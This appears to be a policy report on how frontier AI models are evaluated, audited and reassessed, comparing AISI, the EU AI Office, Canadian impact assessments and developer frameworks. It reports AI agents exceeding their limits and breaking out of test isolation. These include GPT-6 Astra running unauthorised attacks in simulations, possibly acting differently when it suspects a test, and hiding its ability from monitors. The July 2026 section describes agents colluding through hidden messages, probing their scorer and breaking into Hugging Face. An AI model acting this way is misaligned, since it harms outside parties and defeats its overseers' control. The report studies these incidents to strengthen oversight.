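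| | Access to the model | Independence | Time | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | By agreement with the developer | Government staff, but the developer can refuse access | Before release for some models; may continue afterwards | None |
| METR | By agreement, on terms that vary | No payment for evaluations, but limits on what it may publish | Depends on the developer | None |
| Evaluators under the EU Code | The developer must provide enough for the tests | Developer selects the evaluator and normally pays | The developer must allow enough | None; the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
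| EU AI Office | Legal right to evaluate a model | Public authority | Can act before or after release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Private companies also test models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed. Nothing suggests that this relationship affected the results, and Irregular reported a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. But an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill for its next test has a reason to stay on good terms.

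### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its public release to see whether it would act outside the limits of its task. AISI ran the test in a simulation, so the model could not harm real systems, and the filters that normally block such activity were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally went beyond its limits after AISI made the instructions clearer.

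OpenAI's own tests gave a very different impression. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's simulation drew on its employees' ordinary work, while AISI built situations from earlier incidents to provoke a particular failure. A model could improve in ordinary work yet behave worse in a rare situation that matters more. Astra's greater ability could also explain part of the gap, since a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to complete it. But ability is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI reported that Astra also engaged in this kind of activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

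Neither figure predicts how often Astra will do this for a customer. Customers use it with the filters on, and AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. According to the system card, Astra could also deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. An outside test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would have been for an older model.

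AISI had good access in this case. It had the model early and without its filters, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged, and it was free to publish an unflattering result. Time was more limited. The release began 27 days after OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) first warned of a possible Critical rating. AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI may have known them earlier, but customers who decided before then whether to use the model did not.

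AISI had no power to delay the release, and it is not clear that a delay was warranted, since OpenAI's safeguards are designed to block the behaviour in question. But someone other than OpenAI should have been able to ask for a few more weeks.

Testing also continues long after release. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December result in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per success. AISI listed many reasons for caution, including the absence of human defenders and a mistake in its own network that gave the models an easier start than intended. An organisation that had read only the launch documents would have missed this evidence for three months, so developers should add important outside results to a model's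 system card when they appear.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and the accord

Testing a model can't establish whether its developer keeps its promises about security or internal use. For that, somebody has to audit the developer.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it. It can reveal that a developer skipped a test its safety framework requires, but a developer with a weak framework can still pass. The audits may never start if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act.

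Two Californian bills address other parts of the problem. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, so the state would have to withdraw its approval from careless ones. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and allow the public to report misconduct. A registry makes it harder for a discredited auditor to start again with new clients, but it does not change who hires the auditor.

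Embedded evaluators would work inside a company over a longer period, instead of testing one model before its release. ANI reported in September 2026, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Anthropic had committed to admitting third-party evaluators of this kind and that OpenAI had promised to match it. These evaluators could observe models that the company uses internally but never sells, and could ask researchers about recent events, which is often more useful than reading a quarterly report. But an evaluator who spends a year in the company's offices may start to see problems as the company does, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable.

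The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but not the law.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Can the organisation withdraw? |
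|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian peer review | The department | The department, if there is a fee | No, from Level II |
| Illinois audits | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | No, once the duty applies |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, from organisations the state has approved | Probably the developer | Yes, by giving up the legal protection |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | The audited company, from enrolled auditors | Probably the audited company | The bill regulates auditors and does not itself order audits |
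| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it gives up the choice | Open; could be the developer, a foundation or a government | Yes |
| White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Yes |
| EU AI Office evaluation | The Commission | Public funds | No |

In most of these arrangements, the organisation being examined hires its examiner. A two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that this matters a great deal (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then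 polluted less.

An AI audit is harder to check than a measurement of smoke. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor contributed. But Illinois could easily copy the central fund by collecting a fee from each large developer and assigning the auditors itself. Developers would pay about as much as before, and an auditor would no longer lose a client by writing a critical report.

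### What the EU AI Office has done since August

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body compared here. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

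Before August, the Commission's access to models depended on developers offering it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. AISI had already tested Mythos, although it has no comparable legal powers. A good working relationship can give a tester access sooner than a law that has not yet taken effect.

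The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

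On 11 September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

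All of this is still self-reporting, though of a better kind. According to Mondaq, developers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. That gives them a reason not to hide what they know, but it does not reveal dangers they have overlooked. To find those, the Commission has to test models, and the steps that had become public by late November did not include such a test. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups were still urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

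The Commission may not have been ready. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments to test models itself. Four months is also a short time for a new regulator, and a careless evaluation that a developer could easily refute would damage later ones. But developers will not worry much about the power to recall a model if the authority cannot produce the evidence to justify using it.

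### Confidentiality, security and scarce experts

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, since a description of their safeguards could help an attacker and details of the training data could help a competitor. But an evaluator can see more than the public does. Canadian peer reviewers already work this way. They must keep the process confidential, while the department publishes the report or a summary. A developer could likewise redact evidence, provided the evaluator may state in its own words how much is missing and whether the public version gives a fair picture. Otherwise, the developer could remove unfavorable evidence and leave readers thinking there was none.

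Outside testing can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. In ten of 122 runs of one exercise, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the models were not on sale in the configurations AISI used. Testers want models without their usual safeguards so that they can see the full danger, but removing those safeguards also makes a mistake in the test setup more harmful.

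The incident strongly supports isolating laboratories better. It gives little reason to leave tests to developers, because their own cyber tests had led to break-ins at outside organisations in the same year. AISI disclosed the incident and published an update on its security changes on 1 October. Testers could also run the riskiest experiments on the developer's premises, so that the model never leaves the building. The developer would then control the equipment, so the evaluators would need a guarantee that the developer will not watch their tests in progress or train the model on them.

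The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve. AISI needed help from a security firm and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to build the simulated company network for its December test. Running the test was cheap by comparison, at a median of $429 per success by GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Governments could therefore save the most by sharing the design of tests. For example, one institute could build a network while another writes a set of biology tasks. They would have to keep the details secret so that developers could not train models on them.

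A department does not always need a frontier AI expert to check an everyday government system. A retired benefits officer, for example, could check a tool's summaries against old claims. The Canadian guide calls for technical and ethical expertise, and recommends including people from affected groups where possible. It could also call for someone who has done the job the software is meant to support.

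## Repeating the assessment

Assessments go out of date for two reasons. If a system changes and the old answers no longer describe it, it needs a new assessment. If people discover a danger that the questions never covered, the questionnaire or the thresholds need revision. A revision helps only if departments and developers apply it to systems they already use.

### When Canadian departments must assess again

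After launch, a Canadian department must review its AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft added that a senior official must approve each update, and the current rule also requires approval.

The rule does not set an interval between reviews. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many clients, or operate in a quickly changing environment, and for systems at Levels III and IV.

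The more cases a tool handles, the more mistakes a fault can cause between reviews. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 claims a year and a fault makes it wrong in an extra 2% of them, or 200 a year. If only a scheduled review would reveal the fault, the department will take, on average, half the time between reviews to find it. That means about 200 extra mistakes if reviews happen every two years and about 25 if they happen every three months. Both figures assume that the reviewers test the tool, because rereading the form would not reveal the fault.

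The Government of Canada's scope guide lists examples of changes that do and do not count:

| Counts as a significant change | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Upgrading the system's analytical capabilities or functioning | Regular maintenance |
| Changing which clients it affects | Retraining that does not significantly affect its capabilities or functioning |
| Using it for a related service | Security patches |
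| Using it for a different service, for instance in another department | Moving it unchanged to another host, such as a cloud provider |

Formally, these examples determine when a system from before April 2020 first comes under the directive. But newer systems also need a new AIA after a significant modification, and the guide gives no other examples of significant modifications.

The exception for retraining is the hardest to apply, because a department can only find out whether retraining had a significant effect by testing the system. It could test the tool on the same 300 old claims before and after retraining. If the tool left out a decisive fact in 12 of them before and 24 after, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 12 to 15 could easily be chance, but if it were real, it would mean 100 more faulty summaries in 10,000 claims. The guide doesn't say how large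 a difference counts as significant, so each department has to decide.

In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking, in the form's section on safeguards, whether the team would regularly retrain the model or review its rules. Retraining can correct outdated patterns, but it can also introduce new mistakes, so it is a safeguard only if the department tests the result.

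### Three changes to an office assistant

A benefits department that uses a general-purpose assistant will meet changes that the guide's authors probably did not have in mind.

| Change | Does it call for a new AIA? | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Yes, if it changes what the assistant can do or how it works | The vendor |
| An administrator connects the assistant to the claims database | Almost certainly | IT staff |
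| Officers start using it to look for signs of fraud | Yes, because it now serves a different purpose in decisions about clients | The officers |

The vendor may announce a new model to the department only in a line of its release notes. Officers might notice longer summaries, but they won't notice a missing fact unless they read the file. The department could insist on a contract that gives it 30 days' notice and lets it keep using the old model until it has repeated its tests.

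The database connection is easier to notice because somebody has to grant access, but IT staff may treat it purely as a security question. On the older form, the assistant for the pay backlog got four points for linking to other IT systems, so a single connection could raise a project's impact level. The department could require someone from the benefits programme to approve each new connection.

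When the officers start using the assistant for something new, there is no release note or access request to show it, and they may regard the new use as a harmless shortcut that they don't need to report. Their supervisors could ask them every few months what they use the assistant for, and check a sample of the logs in case some forget or prefer not to say.

The assistant deputy minister, who is responsible for the AIA, would probably be the last to hear about any of these changes, so a duty to reassess has to start with the people who see them.

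### What published assessments show about reviews

Published AIAs contain little evidence of how often departments revise them. The Government of Canada's assessment of the tool for recalculating employment insurance claims begins with the questionnaire version, 0.10.0, and the project phase, "implementation". Neither shows whether anyone has reviewed the answers since.

The version number does allow a rough check. According to a release note on the code-sharing site GitHub, version 0.10.0 introduced questions from the directive's third review, which ended in 2023. If a department's latest assessment on the government's portal has that version number, the department has not published one that uses the 2025 questions.

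The portal's dates do not show what changed in a record. The record for the pay-backlog assistant changed 11 months after its release, but the department may have revised an answer or only corrected a link. Each published AIA should therefore include the dates of the last and next reviews and a list of changed answers. Even reviews that change nothing should be dated, so that readers know they took place.

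A new version of the questionnaire does not automatically require departments to redo their old assessments. The rule requires a review on a schedule and when the system changes, but not when the questions change. A department can therefore keep its old answers until its next scheduled review, the date of which it sets itself.

### How the Canadian questionnaire has grown

Officials have revised the questionnaire several times, which answers the charge that it is entirely static.

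| Version | Risk questions | Mitigation questions | Maximum points (risk / mitigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version for the proposed directive | About 57 in total | Included in the total | Not comparable |
| Before the 2023 revision | 48 | 33 | Not comparable |
| Probably from April 2023 | 51 | 34 | 126 / 46 |
| After the June 2025 revision | 65 | 41 | 169 / 77 |

The first row comes from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, and the second from a Government of Canada description that a European association keeps online. The number of questions grew from 81 in the second version to 106 in the fourth.

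The totals don't show all of the changes. According to the Government of Canada's older scoring page, the number of questions about the project fell from 16 to 10 between the last two versions, while the number about the system rose from one to nine. Consultation went from 2 of 46 mitigation points to 10 of 77, so a department now gains more by talking to affected people.

But the revisions took years. The Government of Canada's chronology lists amendments to the directive in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. For the third review, officials consulted more than 30 groups between April and November 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, too late for the consultations. The April 2023 revision added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. The June 2025 revision came almost 31 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the form's examples of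 "generative" models were still two older statistical methods.

Officials worked faster when they did not have to amend a binding rule. They published a guide to generative AI in September 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared, and updated it in February 2024. By contrast, the fourth review of the directive lasted from summer 2024 to June 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the review's stages as research, drafting, consultation, approval and publication.

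Slow revision gives outsiders time to object and means departments don't have to learn a new form every few months. But a government can also provide for emergencies. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) lengthened the interval between reviews to two years, but let the government's chief information officer request extra ones. The chronology shows no amendment between April 2023 and June 2025, even though the spread of chatbots looks like a good reason for an extra review. Officials could have added five questions about generative AI within months and left the rest of the form for the regular review.

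### Whether revisions tighten or loosen the rules

Frontier developers revise their frameworks much faster. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it four times by February 2026, or about every seven months. Google DeepMind published three versions of its framework between May 2024 and September 2025. OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, after 16 months.

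Speed is useful only if the changes improve the rules. The table compares the main changes in both kinds of assessment.

| Revision | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2023 | Covers decisions about government employees; departments must publish the AIA and expert review before launch | More time between reviews of the directive |
| Canada, June 2025 | More detailed questions, more testing and monitoring, more responsibility for senior officials | The 2024 draft dropped a duty to publish the government's own source code |
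| Anthropic, October 2024 | More specific capability thresholds | Repeat tests could be six months apart instead of three |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | An additional threshold for weapons | Nothing obvious |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | More detailed reports on safeguards | Persuasion was no longer a tracked category |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nothing obvious | Security standard no longer had to cover some sophisticated insiders |
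| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and published plans | No more unilateral pledge to pause |

The Canadian changes mostly made the rules stricter, while the developers' changes tightened some rules and loosened others. Two developers also moved in opposite directions on the same risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

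A looser rule may still be better. Anthropic said that longer intervals would help it avoid rushed tests, and two careful tests a year can reveal more than four hurried ones. A looser security rule may also be more realistic, because hardly any company could reliably stop an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service.

The timing of a change to a standard can be more suspicious than its content. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The company may have had sound technical reasons, but it knew which model the change would affect. The Treasury Board has less of this conflict of interest because it writes the rules for departments and is not usually trying to launch the systems itself.

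### When frontier developers must assess again

The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on reassessment. A signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for why the risks are acceptable no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include:

- further training, new tools, or more computing power for answering each request;
- a substantial change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
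- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better test methods, or evidence that the earlier tests were misleading.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the model's report before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

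The last two examples on the list go beyond the Canadian rule, which covers changes to a system's functions or scope. An accident elsewhere can show that a system's assessment was wrong even if the system hasn't changed. Under the Code, a developer would have to consider such an accident, although the developer decides for itself whether it has "reasonable grounds".

California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

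Companies also set their own triggers for reassessment. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model was markedly more capable than the last one assessed, as measured by a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). It also called for one after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a significant change in how people can use a released model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, could require a new assessment.

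### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The most serious agent incident for these rules happened during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when AI agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a better-protected form, was also involved.

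*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

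The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI should have reassessed the test as well as the model.

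OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to stop and reassess.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents gained unauthorised internet access, and an internal team noticed such behaviour at about that time |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test; they advised that it did not need to stop |
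| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' role |

An internal team noticed the behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The criticism is fair, although staff may reasonably take hacking during a hacking test as a sign that the test is working.

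The decision on 7 July is harder to defend. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand how extensively the agents had been cooperating. They handled the incident as a security breach, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand what the agents' messages and internet access meant for containing its models. The agents got out again within about a day.

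OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods knowing what the agents had done.

Outsiders can't fully check this account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore largely excluded the warnings in May and June and the decision to resume testing.

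### Why an assessment at release comes too late

OpenAI did not plan to release the model that did most of the damage, so a rule that requires an assessment at release would never have applied to it.

California's rule covers internal use, but a summary every three months could easily have missed this case. The training runs began in May and June, and the break-in happened in July. Even a summary on 30 June might not have included the agents' messages, because the people who understood the warning were not the people responsible for incidents.

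The Canadian directive has a similar gap. It excludes test environments on the assumption that their results do not affect real clients. That assumption holds for a benefits tool that processes sample claims, but not for an agent that might leave its test environment and affect people outside it.

Release assessments can also miss the danger because they examine a different configuration. In a later OpenAI experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This preliminary result suggests that a model can be dangerous in the laboratory even if it is fairly safe as a product.

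It is hard to assess a model before testing it, because developers run tests to find out what the model can do, but they can assess the test environment first. They could assume that the new model is considerably better at hacking than its predecessor, and check whether the environment could still contain it. They could also begin with short runs. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so a developer could check the logs of short runs before allowing longer ones.

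### Events that should trigger a new assessment

The Canadian examples and the Hugging Face incident suggest the following triggers:

| Event | Who can notice it first | What to do before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, retraining or different settings | Vendor or developer | Repeat a fixed set of tests |
| A new tool, data source or permission | IT or security staff | Assess what the system could now reach |
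| A new purpose or group of clients | Staff who use the system | Assess the new use |
| Unauthorised behaviour during training or testing | Security staff, researchers or automatic monitors | Stop the run and find the cause |
| A serious incident with a similar model | Another developer or a regulator | Check whether the same thing could happen here |
| New questions or thresholds | Whoever writes them | Answer the new questions for existing systems |
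| No review by a fixed date | Anyone with a calendar | Review everything, including the list of uses |

The fourth trigger should not depend on injury, because it is much better to reassess after a near miss than after someone has been hurt. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another clause covers some models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it is unclear whether that clause covers the Hugging Face attack.

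Not every trigger needs a full assessment. If a vendor updates its model every month and a full assessment takes 60 hours of staff time, fully assessing every update would take 720 hours a year. The department could instead run a fixed set of tests on each update and do a full assessment only when the results are worrying. If the tests take five hours and two updates a year produce worrying results, the total would be 180 hours. The department should decide in advance which results count as worrying, or it will be tempted to excuse them later.

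OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also plans to evaluate models throughout their development, including those it never releases.

These measures make it easier to stop a run, but the July incident also involved a bad decision to restart. OpenAI plans to clarify who can approve a restart. That person should not work on the team that needs the test results, and should receive a written explanation of why the incident happened and whether the model might try again another way. The explanation should also cover other models in the same environment, because on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents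 had left behind.

An incident should also lead the developer to revise its questions, because repeating only the old tests could produce the same reassuring result. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked hacking ability, but none of its three categories directly covered agents that cooperate without permission. After the attack, OpenAI set out to define warning signs for this behaviour and began expanding its tests for unauthorised actions.
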